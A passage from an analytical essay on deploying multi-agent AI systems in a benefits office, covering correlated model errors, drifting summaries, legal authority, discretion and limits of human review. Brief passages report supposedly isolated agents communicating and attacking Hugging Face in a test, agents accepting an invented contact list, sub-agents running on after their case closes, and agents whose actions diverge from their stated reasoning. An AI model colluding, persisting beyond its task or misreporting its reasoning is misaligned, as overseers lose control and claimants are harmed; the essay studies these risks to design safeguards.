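Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task that resembles casework more than an exam does. Their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

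Several studies with newer models have similar findings. The most relevant to administration is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one was right. Administrative law was one of the two weakest subjects, with an average accuracy of 71%.

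The models in this test had no access to statutes or the internet, and an agent with a legal database may do better. The vote also included some weak models. A few of the hardest questions were flawed or referred to documents the models did not have, which makes shared failure look more common than it is.

Eligibility decisions are often yes or no. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items in four tasks, such as judging whether evidence supports a claim. Repeated runs of the same model nearly always failed on the same items, with a median correlation of 1.00, so taking the majority of three runs hardly reduced the losses from wrong decisions. For openly available models from different families, the correlation between errors was still about 0.6.

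Li and Hai also show mathematically why adding more checkers cannot solve the problem. If each checker has accuracy p and their underlying judgements have correlation ρ, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ) as the number of checkers grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 90% and a correlation of 0.6, that is 4.9%. One checker would get 1,000 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and a majority vote of unlimited checkers would still get about 490 wrong. If the errors were independent, that number would fall to almost zero.

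The same model gives a rough test of the table's assumption of "half the time". At a correlation of 0.6, a checker that errs on 10% of cases errs on about 39% of the cases the other gets wrong. Half is therefore somewhat too high for two different models and too low for two copies of one model, which is what the housing office has.

People in one profession also make similar mistakes, so AI agents should be compared with officials. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Officials who share a manual, a training course and a supervisor probably make more similar errors than members of a forecasting crowd do, but no comparable figure exists for a benefits office.

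Agents can also reach a false consensus by deferring to each other. Suppose the second checker does notice the free-text box and objects that the woman lives with her brother. If the office lets the two agents discuss the case until they agree, the checker may drop its objection. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier research on debates between agents, in which the pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. It is safer to have each agent commit to an answer before seeing the other's, and to send any disagreement to an official.

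That precaution requires the agents to be separate in practice as well as in the system's design. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on a July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together. The test concerned hacking, and the agents had far more freedom than a benefits office would give its own. But two checkers that write to the same case file can already communicate through it, so the office should verify their separation by examining what each one read.

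### Shared records that drift away from the facts

Agents depend heavily on shared notes because a language model can use information from an earlier task only if the software supplies it again. Agents summarise these notes to keep them short, and later agents summarise the summaries.

Suppose the woman complains, an official corrects the error, and the file says "lives with her brother, separate finances, confirmed by telephone, bank statements not yet received". At the next review, an agent shortens this to "lives with her brother, finances not verified". A later agent writes "two adults, shared address, finances not verified". After another review, the file says "two-person household", and the original mistake has returned, though no agent misread the form again. In a cascade, an auditor can look for the step where the wrong value entered. That is harder here because each version differs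 only slightly from the last, and none of the early ones is plainly false.

The risk grows the longer a claim stays on file. If agents rewrite a note every month, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of losing the essential point, 11.4% of such notes will have lost it after a year. The monthly schedule and the 1% chance are assumptions, but offices do keep some benefit files open for many years.

A shared record can also contain invented information. AI Village is a public demonstration in which several AI agents work together on open-ended projects. In one case, the agents relied on a contact list of 93 people that did not exist, because one agent had invented it and the others treated it as real. This is a single anecdote from a loosely supervised experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does show that an invented detail can persist even when other agents could have asked to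 see the list.

A public office has an advantage over such experiments because it keeps the original documents. It can require every statement in a summary to cite its source document and page, and it can have agents start again from the documents at each review. Both measures bring back some of the work that the summaries were meant to save.

### One word with several meanings

Agencies that exchange data face a further difficulty because they use the same words for different things. To the tax authority, for example, "income" may mean what one person earned in a calendar year before tax, minus certain deductions. To a housing office, it may mean the money a whole household has available this month, and to a student grants office, what the applicant's parents earned two years ago. Each definition is correct under the law that the agency applies.

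Suppose a seasonal worker earns 4,000 a month from April to September and nothing the rest of the year. In January he applies for housing benefit. The tax register correctly gives his annual income as 24,000. To get a monthly figure, the evidence agent divides this by 12 and enters 2,000, an amount he has never earned in any month. That is just over the limit for the benefit, so the office refuses his claim in a month when he has no income.

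Australia's Robodebt scheme made this kind of mistake without language models. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme averaged the annual income across fortnights and claimed debts from people with varying earnings who had received the correct benefits.

Agents may make such mistakes more frequent. When two agencies connect conventional databases, a programmer has to decide which fields correspond and may ask what the other agency means by them. An agent can match two fields because their names look alike, the first time a claim requires it, without any discussion between the agencies. An agent could also catch mistakes. If the tax authority publishes its definitions and the evidence agent has access to them, the agent may detect a mismatch that a hurried programmer would have missed. The office has to test whether it does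 so reliably.

A word's meaning can also change at one agency but not at another. If parliament decides that child maintenance no longer counts as income for housing benefit, the tax register stays the same and every data exchange still works technically.

### Once another agency has acted

As long as the woman's refusal is recorded only in the housing office, an official can correct it by reopening one file. But suppose the office shares its records with an agency that pays a supplement to single parents. That agency's AI agent reads "two-person household" and stops her supplement. A municipal office then withdraws her reduced nursery fee, which depends on the supplement.

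A correction in the housing office does not undo any of this. The other agencies hold copies, and if nobody recorded where an entry came from, the housing office may not know whom to inform. Each agency has also made its own decision, which the housing office usually cannot revoke. The woman may have to challenge three decisions, each with its own deadline, and one deadline may have passed before she learns the cause. By then she may have fallen behind with the rent or given up the nursery place, which correcting the entry does not restore.

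Copies also make the error harder to recognise. When the woman appeals against the refusal, the evidence agent consults the single-parent agency's register and finds her recorded as living with a partner. The two public registers appear to confirm each other, although one contains a copy of the other's entry. This false consensus between agencies can arise even if their agents run on different models.

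The number of errors grows quickly at this stage. If 300 wrong answers a day go unnoticed for ten working days and each record goes to two other agencies, the housing office will have 3,000 faulty claims and the other agencies will have 6,000 faulty entries between them. These figures are again assumptions, and many entries would never lead to a decision. Waiting before sharing new entries would reduce the number considerably, in the same way as holding payments overnight.

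Reid and colleagues distinguish systems by who can intervene in them. Under what they call singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, and each can change only its own part. Government agencies with separate legal powers are closer to the federated case, although citizens may see the government as one organisation. Some failures therefore occur between agencies, where no single agency's controls apply. An agency can still insist that data it supplies carries a source and a date, and that recipients accept corrections automatically. Legal authority determines whether one agency's agent may use another agency's access rights.

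### Structured handoffs

The most direct remedy for misread handoffs is to standardize their format. The record would have to state each occupant's relationship to the applicant, the source of that information and whether anyone has verified it, instead of just "occupants 2". It would 

also have to state whose income is listed, the period it covers and whether it is before or after tax, instead of just "income 24,000". If a required field were empty, the next agent would have to stop rather than guess.

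Barrak's experiment supports this in part. It compared simple chains, in which each agent passed its output to the next, with chains that used a structured handoff, validated output and a saved record of every step. The structured chains were more accurate in 17 of 24 combinations of models and tests, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 36.2. The largest gains came on programming questions. On logic questions, which are more like applying legal rules, no gain in the results table exceeded 3.9 points.

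These figures give less support for using several agents. Gemini alone answered 92.4% of the exam questions correctly, and three Gemini agents with structured handoffs answered 93.5%. According to Barrak, structured chains cost about two to three times as much as a single model and took much longer. An office that wants only accuracy may do better with one good agent. An office might still prefer a chain because the saved steps help it find where an error began. This was easy in the experiment because the correct answers were known, but an office learns the correct answer only if somebody investigates the claim.

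Strict forms can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) found that 22% to 57% of one multi-agent system's errors, depending on the test, came from output in the wrong format. The system ran on a small, older model, and current large models probably do better. In a benefits office, a formatting error is also less dangerous than a misreading, because a claim that stops can go to an official.

Cemri and colleagues raise a more serious objection. The agents they studied failed to exchange necessary information even when they shared a framework and could read each other's messages. They lacked an adequate picture of what information the other agent needed. A standard format helps when designers have foreseen the relevant fact and given it a field. It would solve the problem of the woman and her brother only if the designers had provided for adults who share a flat without being a couple. A free-text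 field for anything unusual would cover more cases, but it brings back the need for interpretation.

### Mixed models

An office can also run its checkers on models from different suppliers, which is better than using copies of one model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents wrote three versions of each program, and a majority vote among the versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models brought less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have produced, and the choice of models made a large difference. The fact that two models come from different suppliers is weak evidence that their errors are independent, because suppliers train on overlapping public texts and test on the same benchmarks.

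The number of models can therefore be misleading. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that process images as well as text, as an agent must when it reads a scanned lease. Their errors overlapped so much that together they had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model scatter randomly around that model's average, and this scatter cancels out when enough answers are combined. But the averages of different models also miss the true value in the same direction on the same questions, and adding more models does little to correct this shared error. This second study used small models, and its findings on numerical estimates may not apply to reading leases.

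A vote among models cannot produce the right answer if none of them has it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3.0% and 8.1%. Chen also found that combinations rarely beat the best single model, although a diverse group did better than a uniform one when the models were equally good.

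Mixed models are more useful for raising doubts than for settling cases. The office could refuse a claim only if all the checkers agree, rather than a majority, and pass the rest to officials, as far as they have time to examine them. Li and Hai found that choosing the number of required votes according to how serious each kind of error is reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for the measured correlations brought the reduction to almost 16%. To apply this, the office would have to state how much worse it is to refuse an entitled tenant than to pay one who is not entitled, though the law may already limit its choice.

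Different models still receive the same instructions. If the office's instructions define a household as all adults at one address, agents from three suppliers will all add the brother's salary to the woman's income, and comparing their results will show no disagreement.

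## Legal authority, technical permission and discretion

The payment agent in the imaginary housing-benefit office can pay a tenant because an administrator gave it an account in the payment system. The account is a technical permission, which means that the computer system allows the agent to perform certain actions. Whether the office may pay the tenant depends on legal authority, a power that the law gives to an office-holder or body under certain conditions. The statute might allow the director of the housing office to grant benefit to a household with an income below 2,000.

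What a system permits often differs from what the law authorizes. A payment system may accept a transfer of 50,000 to someone who never applied, although nobody in the office has the legal power to make one. An official may also have a legal power that she cannot use because her software has no option for it. Human officials usually know roughly where their authority ends. A clerk who finds a colleague's filing cabinet unlocked does not conclude that she may decide the colleague's cases. An AI agent has only the limits set by its instructions and access rights.

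### Acting in a minister's name

Statutes usually give powers to a minister or the head of an agency, who cannot personally decide 10,000 claims a day. The English Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in 1943 in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*. The government had requisitioned a company's factory during the war, and the company objected that an official had made the decision without the minister considering it. The court held that the official's decision was, in law, the minister's own. It reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, and that they answer to parliament for entrusting the work to suitable officials.

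The Carltona principle does not extend easily to software, because it relies partly on the official, and software holds no office. A minister can choose someone of the right seniority and training, and that person can notice that a case is unusual and refer it upwards. The other reasons for the principle still apply, since the volume of work is an even better argument for computers than for clerks, and the minister still answers to parliament. A more modest argument treats software as an official's tool, like a calculator. This works if an official uses the result to make a decision, but in the housing office nobody opens the unflagged claims.

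Australia's legislative drafters do not rely on either argument. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which is advice to agencies and not law, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. It also says that the statute should name, by title, the person ultimately responsible. Statutes usually do this by treating the computer's decision as that person's own, much as the Carltona principle treats an official's decision as the minister's. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* counted 46 instances of Australian primary legislation that authorise automated decisions. The Robodebt royal commission had strongly criticised this piecemeal approach.

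The guidance note defines automated decision-making broadly, including recommending a decision, summarising a file and matching data, but it requires express authority only for making the decision itself. An office could therefore run its intake and evidence agents without a special statute, as long as an official decides each claim. That raises the question of how much the official has to do for a decision to exist.

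### A letter without a decision

An Australian tax case depended on this question. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. The official handling the request agreed to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax, but put off deciding whether to waive the interest. He entered some details into a computer system, which generated a letter from a template and sent it before he had read it. According to the letter, the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on time. The tax office later called the letter a mistake and waived only a very small part of the interest.

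In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the taxpayer argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the letter had already waived the interest and that the tax office could not decide again. All three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, settled the whole debt, but two of them rejected his appeal. They held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but considered the circumstances unusual and unlikely to recur often.

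The third judge, Justice Kerr, would have allowed the appeal. He asked whether the official had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A letter from a tax official whose job was to answer such requests passed this test, even if he had not checked the text, whereas a tax demand from a dog catcher would fail it. Kerr compared the case to an official signing a dictated letter without noticing the typist's error because he had not read it. He also thought that decisions without human mental processes were becoming common. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal because its prospects were too poor (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

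The official in this case believed he needed a superior's approval to waive more than A$75,000, but the template let him send a letter that gave up nearly A$318,000 of the recorded debt. In law he could have waived the full amount, because the A$75,000 limit was only an internal rule.

In the housing office, no official reaches any conclusion on an unflagged claim. If a court applied the majority's test, and no statute provided otherwise, the office's letters on these claims would not contain decisions. Tenants granted benefit could not rely on their letters, and tenants refused it would still have open claims. A court might well avoid this result. The majority said its general test might not fit every context, and the tax official had meant to decide about the interest later, whereas the housing office intends its letters to be final. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on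 the case, argues for a flexible and modern interpretation of the word "decision".

Kerr's approach gives claimants more protection, since the letter is all they see. It would also bind the office to many letters that its agents got wrong. This drawback is smaller than it looks, because a decision that exists can still be unlawful, and Kerr noted that an agency can sometimes disregard such a decision and decide again. But the office would have to show a legal error, rather than simply reply that no human had meant what the letter said.

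### Statutes that let computers judge

Parliaments can remove the doubt by legislating. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with disabilities and spends more than A$50 billion a year. Parliament amended the scheme's statute on 19 August 2026, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) lists automated decision-making among the changes, along with protections and requirements for its use.

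Descriptions of this power differ in scope. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) mentions "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". Before the vote, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. The last of these seems to respond to the Pintarich majority, because if a computer can legally form a state of mind, a court no longer has to ask whether an official formed one.

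The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) objected that the bill would allow a computer to decide a person's support needs, a question with no single right answer. Its Human Technology Institute (2026) argued in a submission of 29 May that the bill offered minor safeguards on notice and transparency while rolling back more fundamental protections for human discretion. A later amendment requires the agency's head to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. This improves notice but does not answer the objection about discretion, because making a computer's decision legally valid does not make the computer better at weighing a person's circumstances.

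In *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the New Zealand Government promises to automate welfare decisions only where they are straightforward and require no discretion, and adds that automated decision-making "is not generative AI". To keep this promise, it must know in advance which claims are straightforward. In Australia, the independent MP Kate Chaney has proposed a general law that would let humans override computer-generated decisions. Her *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the proposal because it is developing its own safeguards.

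### How permission outruns authority

Even with a clear statute, agents can do things that nobody authorised. Suppose the letter agent has no access to the tax register because writing letters does not require it. The woman who shares a flat with her brother asks why the office thinks her household earns 4,300 a month. The letter agent passes the question to the evidence agent, which has access and returns the brother's salary and his employer's name. The letter agent includes both in its reply. Every query came from an account with the right permission, but the office had no authority to tell her where her brother works or what he earns.

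Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a program that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place to save some output, and the program overwrote it. The usual remedy is to check the rights of both the original requester and the program that carries out the request. This is harder with language models because a request may arrive as ordinary text, and any agent can generate the words "needed for the claim". The check is therefore safer in the register's software, which can require a case number and a purpose from a fixed list.

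Permissions can also outlast the authority behind them. Suppose the evidence agent starts a sub-agent to search the tax register every night until a missing payslip appears. The claimant then withdraws his claim and the orchestrator closes the case, but nothing stops the sub-agent, which keeps looking up his income even though he no longer has a claim. If this happened on an assumed 1% of the 10,000 daily claims, 100 more sub-agents would be left running each day. Offices already have a similar problem with the accounts of employees who leave. Permissions that are valid for one case number and expire after a few days would prevent most of these unauthorized searches.

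Personal data can move between cases without any search. If one agent works on two tenants' claims in the same session, details from the first can appear in the second tenant's letter. Reid and colleagues explain that most language models learn to converse with a single user and do not reliably track which information belongs to whom. They cite a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. They also cite research showing that models become worse at withholding information as an interaction grows longer.

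The leak rate in a benefits office could be much lower, because a benefit claim mostly concerns one household, while a meeting summary has to combine what several people said. The finding that instructions did not prevent the leaks matters more here. If the law allows the office to use the brother's salary only to assess a claim, a sentence in a prompt is a weak way to enforce that limit. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each task and each person a separate context. They also describe a method in which agents handle only placeholders, and a trusted program inserts the real data after checking who may see it.

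Existing oversight is poorly suited to finding such problems. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency. Data protection and security units could veto projects, but they usually became involved only when there was a new project or a similar trigger, such as the use of a new kind of data. Governance generally stopped after approval. An agent with access to several departments' databases may later combine them in a new way without a new project to prompt a review. The sample is small and probably more interested in AI than most officials, since all six had attended a course that Schmitz co-ordinated.

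### Where discretion goes

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about the discretion of teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who deal with the public directly and have to ration their time. He argued that their routines and everyday choices effectively become the policy that citizens experience. Some of these choices are formal, such as whether to grant an exception. Others hardly look like decisions, such as whether to call a claimant back or wait another day for a document. In the system-level bureaucracy that Bovens and Zouridis described, whoever sets up the software makes these choices.

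Suppose tenants must claim housing benefit within a month of moving in, but the office may accept a late claim if there was a good reason for the delay. Real statutes often leave similar room for judgment. The provision in the Pintarich case allows the tax office to waive interest if the delay was not the person's fault and they took reasonable steps to limit it. The office may also waive interest if special circumstances make a waiver fair and reasonable, or if a waiver is "otherwise appropriate". No one could list all the facts that would satisfy that last condition.

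A man applies seven weeks late. He writes that he was ill and attaches a hospital letter confirming a four-day stay for pneumonia, which does not explain the full delay. An official who telephoned him might learn that he lives alone and was too weak to leave the flat for a month, and that his sister then sent the form to the wrong office. The official could lawfully accept this as a good reason or refuse it.

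When agents handle the case, much depends on how the eligibility agent's prompt is worded. An instruction to accept medical reasons "if the documents cover the delay" replaces the discretion with a rule that the man doesn't meet. Administrative lawyers call this fettering a discretion. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that parliamentary committees will look for it in any proposal to automate decisions, because a system may apply predetermined criteria inflexibly where the law requires a decision on the merits of each case.

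The orchestrator's threshold for involving an official also determines how often officials can exercise discretion. Suppose 200 late claims with medical excuses arrive each day, and the orchestrator flags those for which the eligibility agent's reported confidence is below 80%. Officials then review 80 claims. If a technician lowers the threshold to 60% because the staff are overworked, officials might review only 30. Fifty people a day then lose the chance to have an official consider their excuse, although neither the law nor the office's policy has changed.

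The evidence agent also chooses which evidence to seek. It might request a statement from the man's doctor or treat the hospital letter as sufficient. If it requests nothing more, the file contains a four-day hospital stay and a seven-week delay, which looks like an easy refusal. The eligibility agent reports high confidence, and the orchestrator does not flag the claim. The case appears to need no discretion only because the evidence agent did not request the information that would have shown otherwise. New Zealand's plan to automate only straightforward decisions has the same weakness.

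The office could instead tell the agent to accept any late claim when doing so would be "fair and reasonable". That would avoid a rigid rule, but it would let the software make a decision that the law gave to an official. To do this, the office would need a statute as broad as the one reported for the NDIS.

Australian aged care is a real example of lost discretion. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines a person's level of funding. iTnews reports that assessors could not override the result, and that many people who asked for reassessment because their health had declined received a lower classification. The department received 834 requests for internal review. The figure doesn't show how often the tool was wrong, because it is unclear how many assessments there were and how many requests were justified. The Senate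 passed a bill to make such tools support professional judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not done so when iTnews reported.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials can also lose their discretion when no AI agents are involved. In the Netherlands, the tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare costs and checked their entitlement later. If parents could not document all their costs, or had paid slightly less than their required contribution, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit instead of just the disputed part. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros.

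The tax authority read the statute as giving it no discretion, and for years the highest administrative court agreed. In October 2019 the court held instead that the authority could take proportionality into account. The words of the statute had not changed, so the authority had arguably had that discretion all along. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

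The affair involved no language-model agents. The authority used a risk-scoring model to select applications for checks, and one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But people made the all-or-nothing rule and most of the decisions to apply it. Keeping officials in the process is therefore not enough to preserve discretion. They also need to know they have it and be free to use it.

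Agents could still have made matters worse. In 2017 a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote a memo objecting to the treatment of a group of parents. Her superiors did not act on it, but the memo later became important evidence. An eligibility agent prompted with the all-or-nothing rule would have applied it to every family, and fewer officials would have seen enough files to object.

### Would agents be more consistent?

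Discretion can also make decisions inconsistent. Two officials may reach opposite results on the same late claim, and a claimant who speaks well on the telephone may do better than one who does not. Agents with the same model and instructions might treat similar cases more alike. An office could also test a new instruction on a thousand invented claims before using it, which would be impractical with its staff. The New Zealand Government expects automation to make welfare decisions more consistent, although this is a minister's prediction rather than a measured result.

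The evidence on whether language models are consistent is mixed. Li and Hai's repeated runs show that a model can be very consistent, including in its mistakes. But New York's MyCity chatbot gave different answers when auditors changed only the word order. An agent that always gives the same result for the same text might still treat two late claimants differently if one writes "I was in hospital" and the other writes "they kept me in for a few days".

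An office can test whether agents decide more consistently than officials. It could rewrite 500 late claims in several ways without changing the facts, and count how often the agents' decisions change. It could then give a sample of the same files to ten officials and compare how much their decisions vary. If the officials vary more, consistency is a good reason to use agents for that kind of decision, but not a sufficient one, because the Dutch tax authority's all-or-nothing rule was consistent too. The argument is more convincing for a smaller role, in which an agent finds similar late claims and shows the official how colleagues decided them. The official can then see when she is about to be unusually strict, and she still makes the choice that the law gave her.

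### The duty to give reasons

Rystrøm and colleagues note that administrative law in most democracies requires authorities to give people reasons for consequential decisions that affect them. These reasons help a claimant judge whether to appeal, and they let a court check whether the office considered the right things. They can do this only if they are the reasons the office actually acted on. A better argument found later may justify the outcome, but it does not show how the office reached it.

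In the housing office, the letter agent receives the outcome and the structured record, and writes a letter consistent with both. The man with pneumonia might read, "Your medical evidence does not cover the full period of the delay." That sentence is clear and true, but suppose the evidence agent had planned to ask his doctor for a statement and reached its step limit before doing so. The man will assume that the office considered his illness and found it insufficient. He may spend his appeal arguing about how ill he was, when he should be asking why nobody contacted his doctor.

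The letter agent took no part in the earlier steps, so its explanation is a reconstruction. Asking each agent to record its own reasoning would help, but those records can also be wrong. Reid and colleagues cite the study by Cemri and colleagues, in which about one in three failures came from miscoordination between agents, including cases where an agent's actions didn't match its stated reasoning. In other cases, no single step explains the result, because the harm comes from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. A truthful letter would then have to describe the sequence of actions, which few claimants could follow.

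Officials' explanations are imperfect too. Officials may decide on an outcome first and find reasons afterwards, and the letter to Pintarich contained a sentence about interest that its sender had never intended. But the sender could testify about what he had typed, what he had discussed with the taxpayer and what he believed he was allowed to do, and the judges relied on his evidence to establish that nobody had considered the interest. No official could testify this way about an unflagged housing claim, so the only evidence would be the logs and whatever text the agents produced.

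The office can narrow the gap by writing each letter from the recorded steps. Every reason would have to cite a rule the eligibility agent applied and a document it had received, and the letter would also list any evidence the office considered requesting but did not obtain. The most useful fact in the letter to the man with pneumonia would be that the office did not ask his doctor for a statement.

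## When human review stops working as a check

In the imaginary housing-benefit office, officials review the claims that the orchestrator flags. If a tenant complains about one, the office can answer that a person examined it. But the review works as a check only if the official could have found a mistake and stopped it. An official who reads only a summary and clicks "approve" leaves the same entry in the log as one who compares the record with the lease.

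### What a reviewer needs

Review works as a check only if the reviewer has time, information, competence, independence and the power to stop the action. Suppose the claim from the woman who shares a flat with her brother triggers a flag this time, and an official opens it before the refusal goes out. He needs time to read the application form as well as the record, and access to the form, because the record shows only "occupants 2". He has to know that siblings who keep their money separate count as two households. He has to work out her income himself instead of starting from the agents' 4,300, and his manager must not mark him down for slowing the queue. Finally, his software has to let him hold back the letter.

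Meeting one of these conditions does not make up for lacking another. An experienced official with plenty of time still cannot learn about the brother from a record that never mentions him. The Australian aged-care assessors had the expertise but lacked the power to override their tool.

Reviewers can find it hard to notice that information is missing. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool. According to a public register of algorithms, caseworkers have the final say over its results. In the paper's hypothetical case, a check against official registers fails because the data are out of date, and the caseworker has to recognise the error. Officials in the housing office would be in the same position with a tax register that runs three months behind.

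Rules on human oversight are often vague about these conditions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an office can avoid that restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and none of them defines the word precisely. Together, these seven suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Their criteria do not include having enough time, although reviewers need a lot of it to consider everything relevant.

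### Review before, during and after the action

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual terms for human review of a system's work. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance.

Approving each case can prevent a single wrong refusal, but it takes the most staff. Monitoring can stop a fault that affects many claims at once. An official might see that the share of refusals has risen from 15% to 25% since nine o'clock and halt the agents, but one wrong refusal would not noticeably change that figure. Auditors could review 300 closed files the following month and find that the agents treat siblings as couples. They have time to read whole files, but by then the tenants have already received their decision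 letters.

The housing office has a human in the loop only for flagged claims. For the others, it has at most monitoring and audits. A minister who assures parliament that "officials review the system's decisions" could mean any of these arrangements.

Agents also make it less clear what the reviewer is approving. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the three models were designed for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories and gives the result to a person. An agent takes many steps before it produces a result. The official who approves the refusal of the man with pneumonia is in the loop for the refusal, but not for the evidence agent's earlier failure to write to his doctor. Reid and colleagues note that the chain of reasoning is spread across several agents and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. They suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct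 a sample of completed cases, and measuring how accurately and quickly they do it.

### How much seven officials can review

Suppose the orchestrator flags 5% of the 10,000 daily claims, and a proper review takes six minutes. Reviewing those 500 claims takes 50 hours. If each official can spend seven hours a day on reviews, the office needs about seven officials.

Now suppose the share of flagged claims rises to 20%, perhaps because a new version of the model reports lower confidence. The seven officials have 2,000 claims to review and a minute and a half for each. To keep spending six minutes on each, the office would need about 29 officials. This is oversight saturation, in which agents produce more than their human reviewers can examine. It can easily go unnoticed, because officials who work faster still clear the queue by evening. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can persist for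 a long time before a specific failure gets through, and that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

Even six minutes may not be enough, because that is less than five seconds a page for a 75-page application like the one in the Borken trial.

The share of flagged cases can also vary widely for technical reasons. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups that differed in details such as whether the model saw examples or wrote out its reasoning first. Accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. But when Yorke flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the set-up.

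The table applies these shares to the housing office.

| Share flagged | Claims to review | Officials needed at six minutes each | Time per claim with 50 hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 90 | 1.3 | 33 minutes |
| 5% | 500 | 7 | 6 minutes |
| 20% | 2,000 | 29 | 1.5 minutes |
| 41% | 4,100 | 59 | 44 seconds |
| All claims | 10,000 | 143 | 18 seconds |

The range in Yorke's experiment partly reflects how the software read the scores. When the model wrote text before its answer, the software sometimes took the score from a word in that text. The scores were also never calibrated, so a score of 0.99 did not mean that 99% of answers with that score were correct. An office could make the same mistakes, and the number of reviewers it needs would then depend on technical details that its managers probably don't know about.

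### Flags that miss the errors

Extra reviewers help only if the claims with errors reach them. In the earlier example, about 960 of the 10,000 daily claims contained at least one error. If the flags were unrelated to these errors, the 5% of claims flagged would include 48 of them. Seven perfect reviewers would correct all 48, and the other 912 would go through. With 29 reviewers and 20% of claims flagged, the office would correct 192. The 22 additional reviewers would correct 144 more claims a day, and 768 would still go through.

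Real flags would catch some errors more often than chance would, such as a lease and a form that list different rents. They would do worse than chance on errors that leave the record consistent. The woman's claim has no missing document or conflicting figures, and a refusal has no unusually high amount to flag. A missing salary that the eligibility agent reads as zero also leaves the record consistent.

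The number of corrected claims is the number of errors times the share that the flags catch times the share of those that reviewers detect. If the flags catch 10% of the 960 errors and reviewers detect half of those, the office corrects 48 claims. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 96. If the flags caught 60% of the errors, the same reviewers would correct 288. An office with poor flags should therefore improve them before it adds reviewers.

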